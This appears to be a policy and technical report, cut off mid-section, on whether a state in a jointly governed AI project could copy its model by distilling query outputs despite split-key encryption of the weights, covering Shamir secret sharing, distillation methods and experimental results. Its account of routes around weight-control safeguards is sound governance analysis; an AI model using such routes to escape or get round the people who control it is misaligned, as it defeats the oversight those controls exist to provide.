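# Distillation and output access as ways around shared key control of AI weights

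## What do shared keys over AI weights control?

Distillation is the training of one AI model on another model's output. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. It also lets anyone who can question a model copy some of its ability without holding the model itself. This matters for proposals in international AI governance under which several states would found a joint project, an AI laboratory they own and govern together, and encrypt its model under keys split among them so that no state could decrypt it alone. Shared key control should stop any one government from taking the model. But member states would join in order to use the model, which means receiving its answers, and a member that collected enough answers could train its own model on them. No such joint project exists yet. The evidence on how well the copying would work comes from laboratory experiments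 and commercial disputes over unauthorized users, and applying it to a member state is an inference.

### Weights, queries and tokens

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes weights as encoding a system's knowledge and guiding how it turns input into a response. They are stored as a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses certain requests.

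A person or program uses a model by sending it text, called a query. Software splits the text into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Chips then combine the tokens with the weights through many multiplications and additions. This calculation, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

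Every pass needs the weights, but the user never sees them. Companies can therefore sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers while the weights stay on the company's own machines. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it offers outsiders API access so that weights, source code and other sensitive information "remain controlled". API access does keep the weights controlled, but the customer keeps the answers. Output access is the right to query a model and keep its answers without holding its weights.

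### Nine holders, six needed

Encryption makes the weights file unusable without a key, which is a number. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide that number among several people so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose there are nine holders and any six should suffice. Whoever sets up the scheme writes down a polynomial,

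q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

in which D is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The first holder receives the value q(1), the second q(2), and so on up to q(9). Two points fix a straight line, and in the same way six points fix a curve of this degree, so any six holders who pool their values can work out the curve and read off the key as q(0). Five holders cannot. For every number that might be the key, exactly one such curve runs through their five points, and because the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, each of those candidates is equally likely. More computing power does not help them.

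Because six of the nine pieces are needed, the lock can still be opened if three holders lose theirs, but any four holders can veto opening it. Shamir recommended the method for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that fits governments fairly well. He also noted that an important holder can receive several pieces, and so have more weight in the quorum.

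When six pieces come together, the whole key exists again in one place. Shamir's example was a machine for signing company checks, which assembles the key from three executives' cards, signs, and destroys its copy. This weakness matters for AI because a model that serves users all day needs its weights in usable form the whole time, so somebody has to trust the machines that hold them. Newer cryptography can avoid assembling the key. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on jointly adapting a model under encryption, relies on a scheme in which the parties compute on encrypted data and a quorum decrypts the result without any party ever forming the secret key.

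### "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most concrete published plan for a joint project with split keys. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which advanced chipmaking depends on. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models. Half of its data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the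 data centers.

MacAskill would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each founding member, so that they could be decrypted only if two thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed. He says this would guard against defection by the United States, for example if it seized the data centers once the project had produced AGI. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he names Shamir's method "or a similar method" for the split. He also concedes there that the United States might not accept shared kill switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

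Votes in the project would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies among them would get no vote. A simple majority would decide most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the vote, including what goals and constraints to build into the model, when to deploy it, and when to release its weights.

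MacAskill gives two versions of that last rule. In the main proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share. If non-founding countries bought the whole 23 percent on sale, they and the United States would hold 75 percent. The draft treaty would then let them deploy a model even if every other founder objected.

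Decrypting the weights would depend on yet another count, in which each founder counts once. Six of the eight smaller founders could in principle decrypt the weights against the wishes of the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file, even though they would hold at most 15 percent of the votes. The United States and four allies could not decrypt them. MacAskill presumably wants this as a safeguard against American defection, but it means that the coalitions able to decrypt the weights would differ from those able to make decisions about the model.

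The draft treaty has no clause on split keys, which appear only in the main proposal. It also has no rule on training other models with the outputs of the project's model, and there is nothing on the subject in the footnotes. The draft gives the project ownership of its models and other intellectual property but does not mention the text the models produce. The nearest restriction is a cap on the computing power a member may use to train its own model without approval. The omission is weak evidence of intent, since MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

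Split weights draw on a research idea called shared model governance. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) asked whether several parties could train a model together so that each must consent to every pass through it, in training and in use. Its technique gives each party some of the model's layers and has the parties exchange intermediate results, which protects the model only as long as retraining the missing layers takes too many resources. Two cryptographic techniques offer stronger guarantees but are slow. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation has each party work on shares that reveal nothing individually. Martic and colleagues put the extra computation for each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multi-party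 computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still reported a hundredfold slowdown for the best encrypted systems. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a single fully encrypted pass takes several minutes even for a model of about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards. The remaining candidate is trusted hardware, chips with a sealed area that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside. Reuel and colleagues called its use for shared governance hypothetical and noted that most existing versions could not cover many AI chips working together.

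### What the keys leave open

Even if shared key control worked perfectly and cost nothing, the keys would control who can decrypt and run the weights, but answers would still leave the system whenever someone used it as intended. Requiring each party to consent to every forward pass would change little. A thousand-token answer would need a thousand consents from each party, and no government could give those one at a time. The parties would have to program a standing consent for approved users, who would then receive answers as before.

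The encryption scheme in *HE-OFT* includes a key switch, which takes a result encrypted under the collective key and re-encrypts it under one chosen party's key, so that only that party can read it. A joint project that answered queries under encryption would need a step like this to make the answers readable. After that step, the reader can in practice do whatever they like with the text.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that someone can process information without being able to read it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result cannot work back from it to the input. Split keys, combined with encrypted computation or sealed hardware, provide input privacy for the weights. Output privacy needs other tools, chiefly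 differential privacy, which strictly limits how likely it is that anyone can reconstruct a single data point from a published result. This works for a census, because readers want totals rather than any household's record. It suits a language model much less well, because a good answer to an engineering problem, for example, displays the ability to solve it, which is both what the user wants and what the owner would like to protect.

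Bluemke and colleagues also describe a "copy problem", in which whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually no technical limit prevents further sharing or misuse. They present API access as a remedy because it lets people query a model without receiving a copy of it. This solves the problem for the weights but not for the answers, which recipients can still share or misuse. A kill switch can stop new answers but cannot recall those a member has already stored. In MacAskill's design, members control outputs mainly through the vote on deployment, and a vote to deploy approves a steady flow of answers.

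### The member as a distiller

A member that wanted to exploit this would start with advantages, chiefly lawful bulk access. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, argue for a partnership of mid-sized economies and count guaranteed access to its own models among the benefits. As an example, they cite European bodies that gained access on 2 June 2026 to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and access returned only when the department's order was lifted on 1 July. States that join a project to avoid such treatment will not readily accept tight limits on how many answers they can get from its models. The episode also suggests a motive for copying, because a member that fears another cut-off has reason to build a fallback while it still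 has access.

The member would also have chips and engineers. MacAskill's draft treaty gives members the right to buy frontier chips as well as API access. Engineers who have worked inside the project would bring home knowledge of how it trains its models, and shared keys over the weights don't protect that knowledge. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every resource level.

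Finally, a state is sovereign over its own facilities, so it could train a student model (one that learns from another model's outputs) in a government data center that outside inspectors may not enter without its consent. Some members could use these advantages much more than others. Hatz and colleagues estimate that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States. The United States, the member MacAskill designed the lock to guard against, would therefore be the best equipped to distill the project's model.

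Most work on protecting AI models focuses on theft. The RAND research institute's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A successful thief gets the exact model and can run it immediately. Split keys are a sensible defense against this, since a stolen file is useless without six pieces of the key. A member that distills the model gets much less, because it must supply a model to train, pay for the training, and accept an imitation of uncertain quality. But it doesn't have to break into anything, so defenses against theft don't stop it.

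A member that trains on the model's answers is closer to a commercial customer who hides behind false accounts, since both work from answers alone. Such a customer breaks the provider's terms, has to disguise who it is and how much it asks, and loses access once the provider notices and closes the accounts. A member can query under its own name, and its ministries, universities and companies would produce an enormous volume of traffic for ordinary reasons. It does have more to lose than an anonymous customer, including its share of the profits and its say in the project. But under MacAskill's draft treaty, training on the answers would not in itself be a breach. If the members added a rule against it, enforcing that rule would count as a major decision, which takes two thirds of the votes. The United States, with 52 percent, could block any such decision, even one against itself, because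 the draft does not require an accused member to abstain.

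## How can one model's answers train another model?

A member state that had stored answers from the joint project's model would still need to use them to train a better model of its own. Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. It then learns to imitate a smaller set of good example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A stronger model, called the teacher, can supply material for every stage of training a weaker one, called the student. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what the teacher's interface has to return.

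### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The best-known method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as well as its top choice. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses image recognition to explain why. Given a picture of a BMW, a classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the classifier generalizes that the label "BMW" alone does not.

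A network first computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each possible output, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is a setting known as the temperature, normally 1. Training then needs a loss, a number that it tries to reduce, and here the loss compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

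D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly. Hinton and colleagues minimized the cross-entropy, which exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so minimizing either one changes the student in the same way.

Suppose a sentence begins "Take the tablet with" and only three tokens can follow. The teacher gives "water" 0.7, "food" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

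0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. At temperature 1, the size of the training gradient on each of the student's logits equals the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token. Training therefore pushes the student's logit for "water" up with a gradient of size 0.2 and pushes the other two down with gradients of size 0.1 each.

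Temperature matters when the teacher is nearly certain. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 to which the teacher gives one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Those numbers reveal what this particular 2 looks like, but they are too small to affect the loss. At a temperature of 20, the 3 has about half the weight of the 2 and the 7 about a third, so the student has to match them. (In the tablet example, a temperature of 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.) The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. When the correct answers are also available, the full loss adds a second term for them:

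loss = T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher at temperature T) + λ × (cross-entropy with the correct answers at temperature 1).

The factor T² offsets the effect of high temperatures, which shrink the first term's effect by that amount. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly small λ.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of this method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples. After a single number was corrected, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the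 large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

### What one sampled word leaves out

A language model's loss is computed at every position in the text, and a complete set of probabilities contains tens of thousands of numbers or more per token. An interface that returns only text gives one token drawn from that set. If the draw is "water", the student trains as if "water" were the only right answer. Training pushes the logit for "water" up by 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the logit for "food" down by 0.3 instead of 0.1. One time in ten the draw is "milk", and training pushes "milk" up by 0.8 and "water" down by 0.5, both in the wrong direction.

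These errors cancel out over many draws. The three possible pushes, weighted by how often each token comes up, average exactly the 0.2 up and 0.1 down that the full probabilities would have given. Sampling is therefore less precise, but a distiller can recover precision with more queries. Estimating the 0.7 to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,100 draws, and a one-in-a-million option appears about once per million draws. Repeating a query doesn't help if the interface always returns the most likely token, because "food" and "milk" then never appear.

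Distillers seldom repeat a prompt thousands of times. They collect answers to many different prompts and fine-tune the student to predict each answer token by token, with the loss

−Σₜ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t. The draws then average out across related sentences. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) credits Kim and Rush with extending distillation to whole teacher-written sequences in 2016. Besides needing nothing except text, this method works when teacher and student split words into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not line up.

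The text can include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its final answer. Training on a trace of two thousand tokens lets the student imitate the teacher's choice of method, intermediate results and checks on its own work, rather than just the one or two tokens of a final answer such as "42". The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning small models from the Qwen and Llama families on traces from its reasoning model R1, according to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face.

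### Tasks, cleaning and grades

A teacher model can also improve the rest of the training material. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank's report on Chinese developers' use of American models, describes four techniques: generating synthetic data, extracting reasoning traces, cleaning data and modeling rewards. The report argues for a policy response, but its account of the techniques matches how developers describe their own work.

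To make synthetic data, a developer asks the teacher for varied problems in a field and then for solutions. The developer discards solutions that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run correctly, and trains the student on the rest. CNAS notes that this data can be used in any part of the training pipeline. Reinforcement learning may need only the problems, since the student produces its own attempts. The developer can also choose prompts that target the skills it wants to strengthen.

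In data cleaning, the teacher marks duplicates, errors and junk in material that the developer already has. Its answer can be as short as "keep" or "discard". This removes poor documents before pre-training and can catch subtle mistakes in worked solutions before fine-tuning. Rating every document in a pre-training collection would take an enormous number of queries, so a developer may have the teacher rate a sample and then train a small classifier on those ratings to rate the rest.

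A grader is a model that scores another model's answers so that the scores can serve as rewards. If the student attempts a problem eight times and the grader accepts three attempts, giving each a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average reward is 0.375. A common training method then makes each accepted attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and each rejected attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.375. Each verdict contains at most one bit of information, but it is still useful because the student has already written the detailed content and the verdict only has to indicate which versions to prefer. Ordinary software can check a sum, but some tasks need a very capable model to judge success. CNAS gives the example of translating an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact.

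CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary, so the definition would not cover a member state that used all four techniques with access it was entitled to.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns to continue passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, and a mistake leaves it continuing text unlike any it was trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this problem by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out a general version, in which the training text can be any mixture of the student's writing and a fixed collection. The teacher's feedback is useful only if the student can already write passably, so the experiments began with fine-tuned students.

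The usual loss reverses the order of the two models in the divergence and adds it up along the student's own text:

loss = average over student-written y of Σₜ D(qₜ‖pₜ).

For the tablet example, the reversed divergence is about 0.092 nats. This version penalizes the student most for giving high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to compute it, which need very different amounts of data from an interface. The exact loss uses the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A less demanding approximation covers only a short list of likely tokens. The most common version needs the least data, using only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The student's score is then ln(p/q), which is +0.34 if it wrote "water", −0.41 for "food" and −0.69 for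 "milk". The average of these scores, weighted by the student's probabilities, is minus the divergence.

Even the lightest version requires an interface that accepts text written by another model and returns the probability the teacher assigns to each token in it, which a chat window does not do. Getting probabilities only for the teacher's own answers would not be enough.

In exchange, the student gets much denser feedback. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for an entire attempt, while a teacher scores every token. The quality of these scores varies. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues estimated for individual tokens which change to the student would most improve its chance of success, and compared it with the change the teacher's scores would cause. The two agreed much better on failed attempts than on successful ones, where the teacher's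 scores tended to be noisy. No single setup was best for all students and tasks.

On-policy distillation started as a method for the later stages of training. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves it into mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. The student continues passages from a pre-training collection for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely next tokens at each step. The method doesn't need a program to check the answers, so it also works on ordinary prose.

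A newer variant works without the strong model's probabilities. In *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a judge reads the student's answer and writes a criticism. A separate teacher model then reads both and produces the token probabilities that the student has to match. The judge need not reveal any probabilities or use the same tokens as the student. A member state could use the joint project's model as the judge and run the teacher on its own computers, where it can see the teacher's probabilities. Hiding the joint model's probabilities would therefore not necessarily prevent token-by-token training. This application is an inference from the design, and it would require the member's own model to be good enough to use the criticism.

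| Method | What the interface must return | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching token probabilities | Probabilities for all tokens, or for the likeliest ones | Pre-training or supervised fine-tuning |
| Imitating the teacher's answers | Final text | Mainly supervised fine-tuning |
| Imitating the teacher's working | Reasoning traces | Pre-training or supervised fine-tuning |
| Generating tasks and synthetic data | Final text | All stages |
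| Cleaning data | A verdict, or corrected text | Before pre-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Grading | A verdict or score | Reinforcement learning |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for tokens the student wrote | Mid-training, or after supervised fine-tuning |
| On-policy distillation from written criticism | Final text | After supervised fine-tuning |

### Open use in 2026

Some distillation is authorized. CNAS mentions that Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone may download, and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its Olmo 3 language model. OpenAI sells business customers tools for making their own versions of its models. Hugging Face reports that Google trained Gemma 3 using a larger teacher model. It also reports that the Qwen3 team had a large teacher score text generated by its small student models, which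 took about a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning.

The more recent use is to merge specialist models. Training one model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on programming tends to damage the skill it learned first. Developers therefore train a separate copy for each field and distill the copies into a single student, which writes its own attempts during training. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialist teachers. GLM-5's developers used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to recover abilities that later training had weakened. The coding company Cursor gives its Composer 2.5 model a hint and trains the same model without the hint to behave as if it had received it.

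In most of these cases, the developer holds the weights of both models and can read off any probability. A member state with output access would have less information, so the success of these pipelines does not show that it could build one around the joint project's model. But the know-how is easy to get, since TRL, a free software library, includes the methods and Hugging Face teaches them in public classes.

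### A copy of the behavior

None of these methods reconstructs the teacher's weights. Hinton and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge can be seen as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, and that people too readily identify it with the model's particular weights. Many different sets of weights can produce the same mapping. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes where their weights appear in the file but leaves every output the same, so no number of answers could reveal which arrangement the owner has.

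Outputs can expose some of the weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites earlier work that used well-chosen queries to extract the last layer of a commercial model, which is a small part of a large network. A distiller normally ignores the weights and trains a student whose size and internal design may be quite different. When the student's answers differ from the teacher's, a member may be unable to tell which is right.

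### Can answers teach every ability?

Some functions cannot be learned from their answers alone, and the clearest example comes from cryptography. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) shows how to build a function that is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random without it. The construction uses a generator that stretches k secret bits into 2k bits that look random. The first bit of the input decides whether to keep the left or right half. The generator then stretches that half, and the next input bit chooses again. After k steps, the remaining k bits are the output.

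They defined a test for learners that closely resembles distillation. The learner may ask for a function's value at any inputs it chooses. It then picks a new input, receives either the function's value there or a random string, and has to tell which it got. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most of cryptography depends), then there are functions for which no efficient learner does noticeably better than a coin toss. Suppose the joint project's model contained such a function, perhaps to sign its messages. A member who collected a billion signatures still couldn't produce the next one, but anyone who held the weights could run the function, so controlling the weights would completely control this ability.

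The obstacle is computation, since the answers themselves contain enough information. A standard result that appears in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey of the field, states that a learner choosing among N candidate functions needs at most

m = (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

random examples to find one that is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a 128-bit key there are 2¹²⁸ candidates, and for ε and δ of 1 percent the formula gives about 9,300 examples. A member could gather those in an afternoon. But the result assumes that the learner can find a candidate that fits the examples, and trying every key at a billion billion per second would take roughly ten trillion years. Nor does the counterexample require an exotic machine. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer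 Neural Networks* (2022) proves, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that neural networks with a small fixed number of layers can hide such functions from a learner that may ask any question.

Theoretical results on distillation itself look more encouraging for the distiller. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) analyzes how many sample inputs are needed to convert a model from one class into a model from another with an error rate of at most ε. When a perfect conversion is possible in principle, a number proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε is enough, however large and complicated the two classes are. For the figures above, that is a few hundred times a constant. The bound no longer includes a term for the number of candidates because the distiller in this theory already has the source model, including its weights. A member state would not have the weights, so the theorem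 mostly describes an advantage that the shared keys deny it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm.

Boix-Adserà's example of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, shows what access to the weights would add. He gives a polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, for extracting the explicit tree from a network that implicitly computes it. The method reads the network's internal activity and assumes that the tree's intermediate steps appear there in a simple form. The best earlier method that used only queries to the network was slower. But the survey describes a polynomial-time way to learn decision trees from queries alone, at least for uniformly distributed inputs, if the learner will accept any program that gives the right answers, not just a tree. In this example, internal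 access helped recover the tree's structure, but queries were enough to copy its behavior, which is all a member needs if it wants a working model.

The result of Golowich and colleagues is closer to real language models. They imagine a huge table with a row for every possible beginning of a text. Each column stands for a continuation plus a candidate next token, and each entry is that token's logit. The table has low rank if every row is a weighted mixture of a small number d of basic rows. The teacher's response to a new beginning then follows from its responses to a few others. Their algorithm picks a set of basic beginnings, predicts other rows as mixtures of them, and tests the predictions on continuations sampled from the teacher. When a prediction fails, the algorithm adds that continuation to its list of checks and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction, and there are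 only d directions, so there can't be many failures. In polynomial time, the algorithm produces a program that generates text with nearly the teacher's probabilities. The program consists of stored logits and a procedure for combining them, and doesn't resemble the teacher's weights.

The theorem requires an interface that returns logits for any text the learner submits. Samples alone cannot give the same guarantee, because even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that researchers widely believe cannot be solved efficiently from random samples. The theorem also assumes that the error of the low-rank approximation falls much faster with rank than Golowich and colleagues measured. In OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did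 learn from a tiny model of children's stories. It produced readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper", but this result is far from copying a frontier model.

Neither kind of theorem settles whether a model can learn ordinary skills such as translation, programming or legal analysis from another model's answers. The impossibility results concern worst cases, proving that every efficient learner fails on some function in a large class, and the proof works by hiding a random key in that function. The teacher learned its ordinary skills by training on examples and rewards, so at least one feasible procedure can learn them. By the same reasoning, the weights could contain a pseudorandom function only if the key was in the training data or somebody built the function in. Learnable skills have regularities that carry over from one case to the next,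 and those regularities also appear in the model's answers.

This argument makes it likely that a member could learn ordinary skills from answers, but it doesn't show that doing so would take few resources. The teacher's developers may have used data, graders and computing power that the member lacks, and a small student may be unable to learn everything a large teacher can do. Isolated facts are a separate difficulty, because the member can't work them out from other answers. If the joint project's model had memorized the melting points of ten thousand unpublished alloys, and no rule connected them, the member would have to find out which alloys to ask about and then ask about each one.

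## How much ability passes to the student in controlled experiments?

Three scores on the same test show how much a student has learned from its teacher: the student's score before training, its score afterwards, and the teacher's own. The share of the gap that training closed is then

share = (after − before) / (teacher − before).

Few experiments report all three scores, and none of the experiments below involved a state. But researchers who fine-tune a student on stored text do what a member with output access would do. Their results should apply to a member if the joint project's model returns similar text and the member has a similar student to train.

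### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on text from OpenAI's models. The best known results were Alpaca and Vicuna, whose developers claimed that Vicuna had about 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitation models. Their students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The main training set held up to 150 million tokens, much of it conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. A second, narrow set contained 6,000 short factual questions, written to resemble those in a test called Natural Questions, with ChatGPT's answers.

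About 70 crowd workers compared the broadly trained models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70 percent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, however, broad training lowered scores. The larger LLaMA fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow set instead raised the larger LLaMA from 20 to 27, which closed 64 percent of its gap with ChatGPT. The same training closed 36 percent of the gap for the smaller LLaMA.

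The crowd workers had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used a list 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the most heavily trained imitation and 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the imitation explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT but got it completely wrong. A government that judged its copy by reading a few hundred answers could make the same mistake as the crowd workers.

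Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly trains it to use what it has already learned. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a model's pre-training data. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting answers and had not used ChatGPT to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

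### 800,000 samples from R1

Most of ChatGPT's answers in 2023 showed little of the working behind them, but reasoning models write down much more of it. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek's R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, averaged 711 tokens per response. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that R1's text includes.

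DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American math contest for strong high-school students, MATH-500 contains easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond asks difficult multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

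| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's text | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's text | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's text | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's text | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
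| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's text | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

This comparison lacks the students' scores before fine-tuning, but the second-last row is a useful substitute. It gives the scores of the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base model after Guo and colleagues trained it without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. Measured from those scores, training on R1's text closed 78 percent of the gap to R1 on AIME, 66 percent on LiveCodeBench, 47 percent on MATH-500 and 43 percent on GPQA. The comparison is imperfect because the two training methods used different amounts of computation. It may also understate what a distiller could achieve, since Guo and colleagues expect that adding reinforcement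 learning would substantially improve the distilled models.

Small students seem to need the teacher most. In early experiments at DeepSeek, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. A later reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3 percent, while the 7-billion-weight student trained on R1's text scored 55.5 percent. When the student answered each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 83.3 percent, more than R1 scored in one attempt. R1 also improved with this kind of voting, to 86.7 percent. A member could therefore make up for some of its copy's weakness by running the copy many times on each problem.

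DeepSeek held R1's weights, but this experiment used only R1's text, which a member would also receive if the joint project's model showed its working. The working matters a great deal for mathematics. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a 14-billion-weight one's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8 percent on MATH-500 when trained on worked solutions and 31.4 percent when trained on final answers alone. Part of that difference may arise because students trained on final answers learned to answer without working the problem out, so it does not measure the gain over an untrained student.

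### Student size and teacher quality

The table shows larger Qwen students doing better with the same teacher. A much more systematic study also varied the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students at Apple with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured each model's loss in predicting text it had not seen and fitted a formula to the results:

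Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

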